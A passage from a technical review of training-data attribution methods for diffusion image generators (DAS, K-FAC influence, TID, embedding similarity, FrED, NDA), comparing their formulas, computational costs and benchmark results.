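In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue that the loss is the wrong target for attribution. It measures how far the model's prediction is from the true noise, so two models whose predictions are off in different directions can have the same loss. The authors give the example of a model trained on cats and dogs that generates a cat. When retrained without the cats, the model generates a dog from the same starting noise, yet the loss may hardly change.

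They also ran a small experiment on CIFAR-2. They deleted 1,000 random training images, regenerated 60 pictures and measured the distance between each picture's old and new versions. That distance had a correlation of 0.257 with the change in loss and 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. Neither correlation is strong, but the second is clearly stronger.

Their method, DAS, therefore estimates the squared change in the noise prediction itself. It uses the full Newton step, including the residual $r_i$ (the model's error on the training image) and the leverage $h_i$:

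$$\tau_i = \left\lVert\frac{g(q)^\top G^{-1} g(x_i)\,r_i}{1 - h_i}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $g$ is the randomly projected gradient of the predicted noise, and $G$ is the matrix built from those gradients.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead kept the denoising loss as the target and improved the curvature estimate. Their method, K-FAC influence, builds the Gauss-Newton matrix by sampling noise targets around the model's predictions and taking gradients of the error against them. TRAK and D-TRAK in effect use the empirical Fisher matrix, which is built from the gradients of the real training examples. On CIFAR-2, sampling the targets raised the LDS only slightly, from 0.252 to 0.267. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues, which set how strongly the matrix scales each direction, raised it more, from 0.206 to 0.267.

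| Benchmark | Training set | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS | K-FAC influence | One retrained model per subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-2 | 0.159 | 0.257 | 0.307 | – | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.103 | 0.161 | 0.237 | – | – |
| | ArtBench-2 | 0.200 | 0.265 | 0.323 | – | – |
| | ArtBench-5 | 0.195 | 0.239 | 0.328 | – | – |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | CIFAR-2 | 0.103 | 0.209 | – | 0.267 | 0.503 |
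| | CIFAR-10 | 0.089 | 0.154 | – | 0.226 | 0.412 |
| | ArtBench | 0.098 | 0.138 | – | 0.169 | 0.213 |

All these figures are LDS values for the loss on generated images. ArtBench-2 contains 5,000 paintings in two styles, and ArtBench-5 contains 12,500 in five styles. The TRAK and D-TRAK figures in the first four rows match those of Zheng and colleagues.

DAS and K-FAC influence can't be compared directly here because the two groups trained different models, but both groups tested D-TRAK. On CIFAR-10, each method scored about 47% higher than D-TRAK did on the same group's benchmark. A better target and a better curvature matrix therefore seem to have helped about equally.

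The last column shows how well a single retrained model predicts the average of other models trained on the same subset, which indicates roughly how much room for improvement is left. The single model has random variation, so a very good attribution method could in principle score higher. K-FAC influence reached a little over half of the single model's score on the two CIFAR sets and about 80% on ArtBench.

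The table also makes some methods look better than they would in practice, because Mlodozeniec and colleagues chose the damping that gave each method its highest LDS. With a default damping value, D-TRAK fell from 0.154 to 0.009 on CIFAR-10, while K-FAC influence fell only from 0.226 to 0.204. Tuning the damping this way requires a set of retrained models, which someone with a large generator will not have.

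Mlodozeniec and colleagues encountered the same puzzle with K-FAC influence that Zheng and colleagues had found earlier. When they tried to predict changes in the evidence lower bound on CIFAR-2, differentiating that bound gave an LDS of 0.136, while differentiating the ordinary loss gave 0.271. The two quantities sum the same errors and differ only in how they weight each noise level. Gradients of the errors at high noise levels were good predictors of changes in the errors at lower levels, sometimes better than the gradients of those lower-level errors themselves.

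They also found that influence functions predict that too many examples are harmful. The formula often predicted that deleting a group of images would lower the loss on a query, but when they retrained without those images, the loss nearly always rose. This may be part of why DAS does well despite squaring its scores. Squaring removes the sign that separates helpful images from harmful ones, but that matters little if nearly all images help.

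### TID and the terms it leaves out

Liu and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2026. Their method, TID, is the one that TIDE imitates. It starts from their definition of influence, the average squared change in the score function, and reaches a usable formula in four steps:

1. Approximate the change in the network's output as its gradient multiplied by the change in parameters.
2. Replace the thousands of output values with their sum, so that each image has a single gradient $g$ at each noise level.
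3. Estimate the change in parameters with a Newton step, $\Delta\theta_i \approx -\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}\,G^{-1}g(x_i)$.
4. Drop the factor $r_i/(1-h_i)$.

What remains is

$$\tau_i \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\big(g(q)^\top G^{-1} g(x_i)\big)^2\right]$$

where the average runs over noise levels. The second step is a crude one, since two output values that change by equal and opposite amounts cancel in the sum.

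TID uses K-FAC to approximate the curvature, along with two design choices that the derivation does not require. It adds exactly the same noise to the query and to every training image before comparing their gradients. It also scales the two parts of each layer's gradient, $a$ and $b$, to length one, so an image with unusually large gradients cannot dominate the ranking.

| Method | Quantity it differentiates | Curvature | Normalisation |
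|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, adapted to diffusion | Denoising loss | Product of randomly projected gradients | None |
| D-TRAK | Squared size of the predicted noise | Product of randomly projected gradients | None |
| DAS | Predicted noise | Product of randomly projected gradients | Gradients and residuals, across noise levels (switched off for the LDS comparison above) |
| K-FAC influence | Denoising loss | K-FAC with sampled noise targets | None |
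| TID | Sum of the network's outputs | K-FAC from the gradients of real training images | Both parts of each layer's gradient |

Liu and colleagues then changed one choice at a time on CIFAR-10 and repeated the removal test.

| Change to TID | AUC | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.835 | – |
| Differentiate the denoising loss | 0.757 | −9.3% |
| Differentiate the squared output, as in D-TRAK | 0.814 | −2.5% |
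| Use different noise for the query and the training images | 0.758 | −9.2% |
| Keep the gradient magnitudes | 0.783 | −6.2% |
| Use sampled curvature, as in K-FAC influence | 0.792 | −5.1% |
| Restore the residual | 0.832 | −0.3% |
| Restore the residual and the leverage | 0.838 | +0.3% |

The percentages understate the larger effects because random guessing would still score 0.5. Using the denoising loss reduces TID's advantage over chance by about 23%, and so does using unmatched noise.

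Restoring the terms that the derivation calls for made almost no difference. TRAK had reported the same for image classifiers, where leaving out the leverage had little effect. The leverage correction that fixed the mean of four numbers therefore has no noticeable effect on a ranking of 50,000 images. A correction changes a ranking only if it differs a lot between examples, and here it probably does not.

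Keeping the gradient magnitudes, as the formula literally requires, made the results worse. Liu and colleagues explain that the size of a gradient depends on the noise level and on how difficult the image is, neither of which has much to do with how the image relates to the query. Using the same noise on both images helps for a similar reason, because otherwise part of the difference between their gradients comes from the noise.

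So a more faithful derivation does not reliably give a better ranking. Most of the accuracy comes from choosing a good quantity to differentiate and from removing irrelevant variation before comparing gradients. But the scores then lose their original meaning. The influence function in the mean example predicted a change of −1.5 in definite units. TID's scores are squared and normalised, so they can rank images by importance but do not show how much the output would change or in which direction.

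The ablations cover only one dataset, and Liu and colleagues give no standard errors for the altered versions. The standard error for the full method was 0.027 over six runs, so the smaller differences, such as the 0.043 for sampled curvature, are less certain than the larger ones. The sampled curvature result also conflicts with Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who found sampled curvature slightly better. The two groups used different targets, normalisation and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement, so it is too early to say which kind of curvature is right for diffusion models.

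### Where the computation goes

In all of these methods, most of the computation now goes into gradients for the training set rather than the inverse matrix. A diffusion model behaves differently at each noise level, so each of the $N$ training images needs a forward and a backward pass at each of $M$ noise levels, or $N \times M$ of each in total.

On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 100 noise levels, D-TRAK needs 5 million forward and backward passes. Zheng and colleagues trained their model for 200 rounds through the data, or 10 million passes. Attribution therefore starts with about half as many passes as training, and using all 1,000 noise levels would take five times as many as training. This is far less compute than retraining for each image, but it is still a lot for a model that took a lot of compute to train.

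What happens next depends on what a method can store. In the table, $Q$ is the number of queries traced together, and the entries count forward and backward passes.

| Method | Once per training set | What it stores | For each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, D-TRAK | $NM$ | $N$ shortened gradients of length $k$ | $M$ |
| DAS | $NM$, plus $NM$ forward passes | $N$ shortened gradients of length $k$ | $M$ |
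| K-FAC influence | $NM$ | Two small matrices per layer | $M + NM/Q$ |
| TID | $NM$ | Two small matrices per layer | $M + NM/Q$ |

Methods that use random projection average each image's gradient over the noise levels, project the average to a shorter vector, and store it. A new query then needs only its own $M$ passes and one quick multiplication with the stored vectors. This practical advantage partly makes up for the distortion that projection introduces.

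K-FAC influence uses full-length gradients, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues store the query gradients rather than the training gradients and go through the training set again for each batch of queries. They compress each stored number to one byte, which hardly changes the rankings. For a service that constantly receives new queries, they suggest storing compressed training gradients instead. With 38.3 million parameters and 50,000 images, that would take about 1.9 terabytes, which is possible but awkward, and the total grows with both the model and the dataset.

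TID cannot use either kind of store. It compares the query with a training image at each noise level, squares the result, and then averages over noise levels. Averaging the gradients first would give a different answer. Suppose both images have a gradient of 1 at one noise level and −1 at another. Both averages are zero, so comparing them gives an influence of zero. Comparing the gradients at each noise level gives $1 \times 1 = 1$ and $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$, and the average of the squares is 1.

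TID would therefore have to keep a separate record for every image at every noise level. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 thumbnail photographs and 32 noise levels, that makes 1.6 million records. Each record is large because the network processes an image as many small patches and produces a pair of lists $a$ and $b$ for each patch in each layer. Liu and colleagues put the total at about a petabyte, or roughly 600 megabytes per record. The K-FAC matrices take only about 2.4 gigabytes, so TID stores those and recomputes everything else.

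Tracing one picture with TID takes another 1.6 million forward and backward passes, about 6% of the number used to train the model. Tracing 20 pictures together reduces this to 80,000 per picture. This is acceptable for a research experiment but not for a service that must answer one user at a time, which is the reason for TIDE.

The other way to save computation is to reduce $N$ or $M$. Zheng and colleagues found that D-TRAK with 10 noise levels beat TRAK with 100, so a better target can reduce the computation needed. Lin and colleagues took gradients from only part of the network, and also used CLIP to select the 1,000 training images most similar to the query, giving every other image a score of zero. They reported that both shortcuts worked on CIFAR-2. The second saves the most computation when the collection is large and there are only a few queries, but it assumes that the images that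 influenced a picture look like it.

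## Does similarity to the output identify influential training data?

The simplest way to avoid gradients is to ignore the generator and look for training images that resemble the query. An encoder network turns the query into an embedding $u$ and each training image into an embedding $v_i$. The method then ranks the training images by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v_i) = \frac{u^\top v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

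Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Most researchers compute these lists with CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, or DINO, which learned from images alone.

The encoder processes each training image once. Each new query then needs one more encoder pass and a search through the stored embeddings. Serrà and colleagues timed several methods on a single H100 graphics processor. CLIP took 0.1 to 0.3 minutes per query, while D-TRAK and DAS took 36 to 114 minutes.

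### Where resemblance and influence part

Similarity can mislead when the training set contains duplicates. As with the two lighthouse photographs, neither of two identical copies has much influence on its own, but if they are the training images most like the query, they tie for first in the ranking. Similarity therefore scores each copy too high, although it picks the right pair to delete, because deleting both may change the picture a lot.

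This deletion test works only if the evaluator deletes all the copies. If a collection contained 1,000 near-copies and the evaluator deleted the top 500, the other 500 would remain and the regenerated picture might hardly change. Large collections contain clusters like this. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023) examined pictures that Stable Diffusion had copied from LAION, its training collection of captioned web images. It found several similar training images for a single copied picture, and a sharp drop in score between those and the rest of the collection.

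A similarity search can also miss influential images that look different from the output. A model that draws a zebra on a wet beach may have learned from photographs without zebras how wet sand reflects light. CLIP and DINO summarise a whole image in one list of numbers, so a photograph that shares only the reflections with the output may rank low.

Even so, similarity is quite informative about influence. CLIP similarity beat chance in the removal tests of Serrà and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Murata and colleagues, CLIP similarity agreed with retraining on the most influential class for 66.2% of the pictures, compared with 60.9% for D-TRAK and 11.8% for TRAK. Guessing would give 10%. Murata and colleagues conclude that similarity is insufficient, since GUDA reached 72.7%. But CLIP similarity doesn't require access to the generator, and it still beat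 D-TRAK and TRAK, which use the generator's gradients.

Agreement between several methods on the top images is weak evidence that those images influenced the output. When Wang and colleagues compared methods side by side in 2024, their own method and the alternatives all tended to return images that looked like the query, such as buses for a picture of a bus. Their method matched finer details, including the pose of the bus and the number of skiers in another picture, but looking at the returned images could not show which of them had influenced the output. Overlap between two such lists may only mean that both methods find images of buses, so Wang and colleagues also tested the images by deleting them and retraining.

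### Creating pictures with a known source

An encoder trained for another purpose is unlikely to be ideal for attribution, but tuning it is difficult because nobody knows the true sources of an ordinary generated picture. In 2023 Wang and colleagues addressed this by making pictures with a known source, an approach they called attribution by customisation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a chosen image, the exemplar, and generated new pictures of the same object. The exemplar must have influenced these pictures, because the fine-tuning used nothing else. Each fine-tuning run took about six minutes.

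They repeated this with 6,930 photographs of objects, one per model, and with 11,362 small sets of artworks, each in a single style and averaging about seven images. This produced more than 18,000 fine-tuned models and over 4 million pictures. Some prompts placed the object in a new situation or rendered it in another medium, such as watercolour. Others asked for a new subject in the exemplar's style.

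Wang and colleagues then tested how well encoders could find the exemplar among a million random LAION images. They measured recall at 10, the share of exemplars that appear in the top ten results. Random guessing would give a recall of about 0.00001. To improve on the standard encoders, they added a linear layer to each and trained that layer to place generated pictures close to their own exemplars and far from others.

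| Encoder | Objects, before tuning | Objects, after tuning | Styles, before tuning | Styles, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| DINO | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The standard encoders did far better than chance, and tuning improved both. But recall depended heavily on how much the output looked like the exemplar. For object classes not used in tuning, standard DINO found 85% of the exemplars when the prompt described an ordinary scene, but only 57% when it asked for another medium. CLIP's recall fell from 64% to 29%. The same fine-tuned models produced both kinds of picture, so the exemplar had influenced all the pictures.

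The exemplars in this benchmark did influence the generated images, but the benchmark favours methods that measure resemblance. Wang and colleagues removed object categories for which the fine-tuned models did not reproduce the exemplar faithfully. This made the dataset cleaner but also removed many of the cases in which influence and resemblance might differ. The generated images also depend heavily on Stable Diffusion's original training images, all of which the benchmark counts as wrong answers.

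It is also unclear how much the encoders learned about influence from the tuning. As a control, Wang and colleagues tuned them on pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from captions of the real images, without being fine-tuned on those images. This raised CLIP's average recall from 0.271 to 0.359. Tuning on the same number of customised pictures raised it only slightly more, to 0.363. DINO's recall rose from 0.376 to 0.393 with the control pictures and to 0.406 with the customised ones. Most of CLIP's improvement therefore did not depend on a known influence. CLIP may simply have become better at matching real images with generated pictures of the same thing.

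To test whether these results extend to ordinary training, where a model learns from many unrelated images at once, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on random sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 MSCOCO photographs. They then looked for those photographs among LAION images. Encoders that did well on the original benchmark usually did well here too, but the relationship weakened at 1,000 photographs.

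The 2024 removal test by Wang and colleagues was a harder check because it used a model trained from scratch on all of MSCOCO. With each encoder's top 4,000 photographs deleted, the loss on the query rose by 0.0069 for tuned CLIP and 0.0064 for standard CLIP, compared with 0.0035 for random deletions. The loss rose by 0.0081 for DINO with or without tuning. The standard errors for CLIP and DINO were about 0.0003, so CLIP's small gain from tuning may be noise. Tuning on customised models therefore did little or nothing to improve attribution for a model trained in the ordinary way.

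In 2025 Wang and colleagues tuned embeddings to reproduce the rankings of their unlearning method instead. Caption embeddings matched those rankings better than image embeddings before tuning but worse after it, and a combination of the two matched best after tuning. In the 2024 removal test, however, deleting the photographs with the most similar captions raised the loss by only 0.0055, less than deleting those with the most similar CLIP or DINO image embeddings. An embedding can therefore match a slow method's ranking better and still be worse at finding images whose removal raises the loss.

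### Weighting similarity by image quality

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *GMValuator*, use similarity to value training images over a whole set of generated pictures. Their method does the following for each generated picture:

1. Find the $k$ most similar training images with compressed CLIP embeddings.
2. Measure the distance $d_i$ from the picture to each of those images with DreamSim, a network designed to match human judgements of similarity.
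3. Rate the picture's quality from 0 to 1 with another network, and call the rating $q$.
4. Give each of the $k$ images the score below, and give every other training image zero.

$$V_i = q\,\frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-d_j}}$$

A training image's value is the sum of its scores over all the generated pictures. Each score is multiplied by the generated picture's quality rating, so resembling a bad picture adds little to the value. The rating doesn't change the ranking for a single query, because it multiplies every score by the same number.

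If the scores determine payment, the formula also lets owners earn more by duplicating their images. Suppose $k$ is at least 3 and only two training images are close to a picture, at distances of 0.2 and 0.5. The closer image gets about 57% of the credit. If its owner adds an identical copy, the two copies together get about 73%. Yang and colleagues assume that the training set contains no duplicates, so anyone using the method would have to remove them first.

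The tests mostly measured retrieval. One measured how often the highest-ranked training images belonged to the same class as the generated picture. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, 79% of the top 30 images did, compared with 73% when the method used CLIP without DreamSim. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, DreamSim raised the figure from 56% to 77%. For generated faces, 99% of the top five training images matched the face in gender and 97% matched on eyeglasses.

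These results show that DreamSim finds better visual matches, but a method that returned any 30 aeroplanes for a generated aeroplane would score 100% on the class test. Another test added 100 noisy images to a set of handwritten digits and checked whether they received low values. Since noisy images do not look much like the generated digits, a similarity-based method should pass this test whether or not it measures influence.

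An experiment by Yang and colleagues came closer to testing influence. They split the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes into two sets, trained a generator on one, and then valued the images in both. Images not used in training cannot have influenced the generator, so a perfect method would give them a value of zero. On average, the unused images received about a twelfth as much value as the training images when the generator was a diffusion model, and about a fifth as much when it was BigGAN.

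This was an easy case because Yang and colleagues chose sets that did not overlap in the embedding space, so the unused aeroplanes tended to look different from those the generator was trained on. The experiment shows that similarity can separate two visually distinct sets, but not that it can identify which aeroplanes within the training set influenced the output. None of the paper's four evaluation criteria involves deleting highly ranked images and retraining.

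### Comparing descriptions instead of embeddings

A similarity score doesn't show an artist what a picture has in common with their work. Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2025), in *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs*, therefore compare written descriptions of images. They give LLaMA 3.2 Vision, a language model that accepts images, an image and a fixed vocabulary for its subject. The model returns short statements, such as that a garment has a striped pattern. These form a knowledge graph, which links each image to its attributes. The method then ranks training images by how many attributes they share with the query image.

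The fixed vocabulary matters a lot. With it, the language model produced an average of 7.9 statements per image, compared with 3.4 without it.

Aivalis and colleagues tested the method by retraining a small text-to-image generator on 44,000 fashion photographs. In each of ten experiments, they generated pictures for 15 prompts, deleted the training images that the method ranked highest, retrained from scratch and generated the pictures again. They did the same with an earlier method that searches captions and then compares embeddings.

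Aivalis and colleagues reported an embedding similarity before and after the deletions, presumably between the generated pictures and the training images retrieved for them. Averaged over the ten experiments, it fell from 0.534 to 0.498 with the earlier embedding method and to 0.500 with the knowledge graph. They conclude that the graph finds influential images about as well as embeddings do. The two methods did perform about equally, but the paper reports no control with random deletions. Retraining on a smaller dataset could lower the similarity by itself, so both scores could have fallen even if neither method found influential images.

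Their second study, which involved no retraining, examined pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. They described ordinary images and Ghibli-style versions of them, then kept only the attributes that the restyling had added. Of 1,519 such attributes, all but 40 also appeared in descriptions of frames from ten Ghibli films. Aivalis and colleagues treat this as evidence that the generator had learned stylistic patterns from the films. However, the study did not compare other animated films, many of which might match just as well on broad attributes such as mood, lighting and colour. Each of the ten films accounted for between 9% and 11% of the matches, as one would expect if most of the attributes were generic.

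### FrED and the tenth power

In *FrED*, the same group (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) later combined a knowledge graph with embeddings and tested the result against models retrained on random subsets. The method starts with a larger CLIP-type encoder, ViT-g-14. It raises each image's similarity to the query to the tenth power, then multiplies the result by a factor that is lower for images with many close neighbours. This factor partly addresses the problem of duplicates, because an image with many near-copies gets less credit.

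For paintings, the graph contains information from WikiArt, Wikipedia and DBpedia about genres, movements, and who taught or influenced whom. A generated picture has no such history, so a small network learns to estimate from an image where it would belong in the graph. The method ranks the training paintings by their closeness to that position. If $S_i$ is a painting's score from the embeddings and $R_i$ is its rank in the graph, its final score is

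$$\alpha_i = S_i\left(1 + \frac{W}{c + R_i}\right)$$

where the constants $W$ and $c$ control the size of the boost and how quickly it shrinks further down the ranking.

Aivalis and colleagues applied FrED to flood forecasts and paintings. For the floods, they searched for similar past floods and state that they did not measure influence on the forecasting model. With the graph added, 65.7% of the top ten results came from the same country as the forecast flood, up from 50.9%. This improvement is not surprising, because the graph contains the countries and locations of the floods.

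The painting study did measure influence, using the benchmark from Zheng and colleagues, in which each retrained model is a copy of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on a random half of the paintings. The table gives LDS values for generated pictures and for real paintings that the models had not trained on, with the parts of FrED added one at a time.

| Method | ArtBench-2, generated | ArtBench-5, generated | ArtBench-2, real | ArtBench-5, real |
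|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.088 | 0.066 | 0.089 | 0.066 |
| ViT-g-14 similarity | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| Raised to the tenth power | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| With less credit for images with close neighbours | 0.208 | 0.180 | 0.285 | 0.281 |
| With the graph (full FrED) | 0.213 | 0.184 | 0.291 | 0.289 |
| TRAK | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.273 | 0.210 |
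| D-TRAK | 0.265 | 0.239 | 0.324 | 0.275 |
| DAS | 0.323 | 0.328 | 0.408 | 0.377 |

FrED did much better than ordinary similarity and came close to some gradient-based methods. It beat D-TRAK on the real paintings in ArtBench-5, but DAS was well ahead throughout.

Most of the improvement came from raising similarity to the tenth power. With ordinary similarity, a painting at 0.9 counts only 1.5 times as much as one at 0.6. A random half of the training set contains thousands of loosely similar paintings, and together they can outweigh the few close matches when the LDS adds up the scores. At the tenth power, the painting at 0.9 counts about 58 times as much as the one at 0.6.

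But raising positive scores to the tenth power does not change their order. A removal test would delete the same top 2% of paintings either way, so this step could not improve its result. In 2024 Wang and colleagues had warned that the LDS assumes additive scores, which does not hold for methods that match image features. The low LDS of ordinary similarity may therefore reflect badly scaled scores more than a bad ranking. Aivalis and colleagues did not apply the tenth power to the CLIP baseline, so FrED's large lead over CLIP is weak evidence of which method better finds the most influential paintings.

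The graph contributed much less. Adding it raised the LDS by 0.004 to 0.008, and on generated pictures the gain was well within the reported uncertainty of 0.011 to 0.017. When Aivalis and colleagues gave the graph and the embeddings equal weight, the LDS was lower than with embeddings alone. The graph may still help explain a match, for example by showing that two painters had the same teacher.

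## How can influence be calculated from image patches alone?

Like embedding similarity, Nonparametric Diffusion Attribution (NDA) compares the query with the training images without using the generator. But it derives its measure of similarity from the mathematics of denoising. Zhao and colleagues started from an exact formula for the score function that a diffusion model should learn and a theory of how real models depart from that formula.

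### The score function of a finite training set

When training adds noise to one of $N$ images $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the result falls somewhere in one of $N$ Gaussian clouds. Each cloud is centred on a training image shrunk by the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and has variance $v_t = 1 - \bar\alpha_t$. The probability of a noisy image $x_t$ is therefore the average of $N$ bell curves, and the score function has an exact formula:

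$$s(x_t, t) = \frac{1}{v_t}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_n - x_t), \qquad w_n = \frac{e^{-d_n/2v_t}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{-d_m/2v_t}}$$

$d_n$ is the squared distance between $x_t$ and the shrunken image $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_n$. Each training image pulls the noisy image towards itself with strength $w_n$, the probability that $x_t$ was $z_n$ before noise was added. The weights $w_n$ form a softmax, meaning each is an exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so they add to 1.

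Each weight gives one training image's share of the denoising, so the weights look like attribution scores. But a model that followed the formula exactly could only reproduce its training set. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) attributes this to a feedback loop in which a training image's weight grows as the noisy image gets closer to it, which pulls the noisy image closer still.

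The loop acts fast because distances between whole images are large. At a noise variance of 0.5, a training image that is closer than another by 10 in squared distance gets about 22,000 times as much weight. Gaps of that size are common because each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so almost all the weight soon goes to one image.

Every new picture from a diffusion model therefore results from the network failing to learn the ideal score function. An attribution method for new pictures needs a formula for what the network learns instead.

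### Where networks depart from the ideal

In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) compared four CIFAR-10 models with the ideal denoiser at 150 noise levels. Two were U-Nets, the convolutional design that most image generators in this literature use, and two were transformers. All four closely matched the ideal denoiser when the noise was very weak or very strong. They deviated from it when the standard deviation of the noise was between about 0.3 and 10, but made similar errors despite their different designs.

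The errors suggested that each output pixel depends mainly on nearby input pixels. Niedoba and colleagues measured how strongly each output pixel of one network responded to each input pixel. At a noise level of 0.03, half of the total response came from a patch 3 pixels wide, and at a level of 30, half came from a patch 13 pixels wide. The ideal denoiser, by contrast, uses every pixel to set its weights.

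Training does little to correct this because a local calculation usually gives the right answer. When the noise is weak, even a small patch of a noisy training image is enough to identify the image. When the noise is very strong, even the whole image is not enough, so calculations from the patch and from the whole image both give nearly equal weight to every training image. The two calculations disagree much only at intermediate noise levels.

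### From whole images to patches

Kamb and Ganguli derived the best score function a network can learn under two restrictions, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the direction of change at a pixel depends only on a patch of $P \times P$ pixels around it. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network follows the same rule at every position. Convolutional networks nearly satisfy both restrictions because they apply the same small filters across the whole image.

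The answer has the same form as the ideal score function, but the average now runs over every patch $u$ from every position in every training image. For the pixel at position $\ell$,

$$s(x_t, t, \ell) = \frac{1}{v_t}\sum_{u} w_\ell(u)\,(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u_0 - x_{t,\ell})$$

where $u_0$ is the pixel at the centre of the patch. The weight $w_\ell(u)$ is a softmax again, this time of the squared distance between the shrunken training patch and the noisy patch around $\ell$. Two distant pixels can now follow different training images, so the model can assemble a new picture from many sources.

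Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. They prove that if sampling converges, every pixel of the final image equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Their simplest example has a training set of one black image and one white image, with patches 3 pixels wide. The ideal score function could generate only those two images, while the local version can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3-by-3 patch around it. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size.

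They first measured the best patch width at each sampling step in the trained networks. It shrank as sampling went on, to less than about 5 pixels near the end. To test the theory, they then started it and a trained network from the same noise and compared the two pictures. For small convolutional models of digits, clothes, faces and CIFAR-10 photographs, the median $r^2$ was about 0.9 or higher, where 1 would mean that the theory predicted every pixel. The theory also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps, parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart don't affect each other, so nothing ensures that trousers have two legs.

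### Where the patch theory fails

Many image generators also contain self-attention layers, which let any part of an image affect any other. For a U-Net with self-attention trained on CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still above the ideal score function's 0.48. In the largest group of samples, the network produced a recognisable object where the theory predicted a jumble with a similar layout. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) cites other work in which a single self-attention layer at the end of the network organised plausible patches into a coherent image.

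This problem affects NDA because Zhao and colleagues tested it on models that follow the original 2020 design for diffusion U-Nets, which Kamb and Ganguli credit with introducing self-attention. The theory behind NDA's scores therefore probably describes those models only in part.

Long-range structure limits any local method. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* divides generation into an early and a late phase, separated by a narrow transition in which local denoisers must fail. Experiments on handwritten digits located this transition.

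Equivariance is the less reliable of the two assumptions. In aligned face photographs, eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place, and a network can learn these positions. Kamb and Ganguli found that a U-Net trained on faces fitted the theory better when each patch could come only from the same position in a training image. Niedoba and colleagues also restricted patches to the same position, and found this particularly helpful for faces. NDA lets patches come from any position, even when the query is a face.

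*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) tests these theories by generating 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with each formula and comparing them with a neural network's pictures from the same noise.

| Formula | $r^2$ | Mean squared error × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal score function (whole images) | −0.14 | 17.90 |
| Square patches from the same position | 0.58 | 7.17 |
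| Square patches from any position (the basis of NDA) | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| Patches shaped by the network's sensitivity | 0.67 | 4.18 |
| Patches shaped by correlations between pixels | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| Linear filter | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| A second neural network | 0.93 | 1.51 |

Formulas that use patches are far better than those that use whole images, but a second neural network is far better than any of the formulas. The patch-based pictures had roughly the right layout but lacked global coherence. Letting patches come from any position helped on CIFAR-10, but when Niedoba and colleagues added shifted copies of the training images to another patch method, this did not help consistently across noise levels.

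The linear filter uses only the mean of the training images and the correlations between their pixels, so it has no weights for individual images. Yet it predicted the network's pictures better than NDA's formula did, by both measures. A formula can therefore predict a picture fairly well without identifying the training images behind it, so the patch theory's accurate predictions are only indirect evidence that its weights identify the right images. Those weights need to be tested separately against retrained models.

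Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to correlations between nearby pixels in the images, because even the best linear denoiser is local. That would suit NDA, which has no model and can use only properties of the data. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, present evidence that the network matters too. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 face photographs. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times inside the network, generated new faces. A version that shrinks it four times mostly copied training images, and one that shrinks it twice produced distorted faces.

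NDA should still work for the model that copies, because nearly every patch of the query will match the same training image. It is less reliable for two models that both generate new pictures but combine information over different distances, because it would use the same patch sizes for both.

### The steps of the algorithm

Niedoba and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that patch weights could help identify the training images behind a picture. NDA turns the weights into scores as follows:

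1. Add noise to the query at five steps: 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 out of 1,000.
2. At each step, take the patch around every pixel of the noisy query, padding the edges with zeros.
3. Compare that patch with every patch of every training image, and turn the squared distances into softmax weights.
4. For each training image, add up the 100 largest weights.
5. Repeat the calculation with both sets of patches averaged down to half resolution, and blend the two sets of weights.
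6. Add up the results over all positions in the query, then average over the five steps.

Patch widths vary with the noise. On CIFAR-2, Zhao and colleagues found that the best widths were 5, 7 and 9 pixels at steps 100, 200 and 300, and 21 pixels at steps 400 and 500. The half-resolution comparison adds information about broader shapes. Its best width at step 100 was 8 pixels instead of 5.

At each pixel of the query, the weights of all the training patches add up to 1, so the weights for a 32-by-32-pixel query total 1,024. If NDA kept every weight, a training image with a score of 3 would get credit for the equivalent of three pixels. Scores are never negative, so NDA can't identify training images that made the query less likely.

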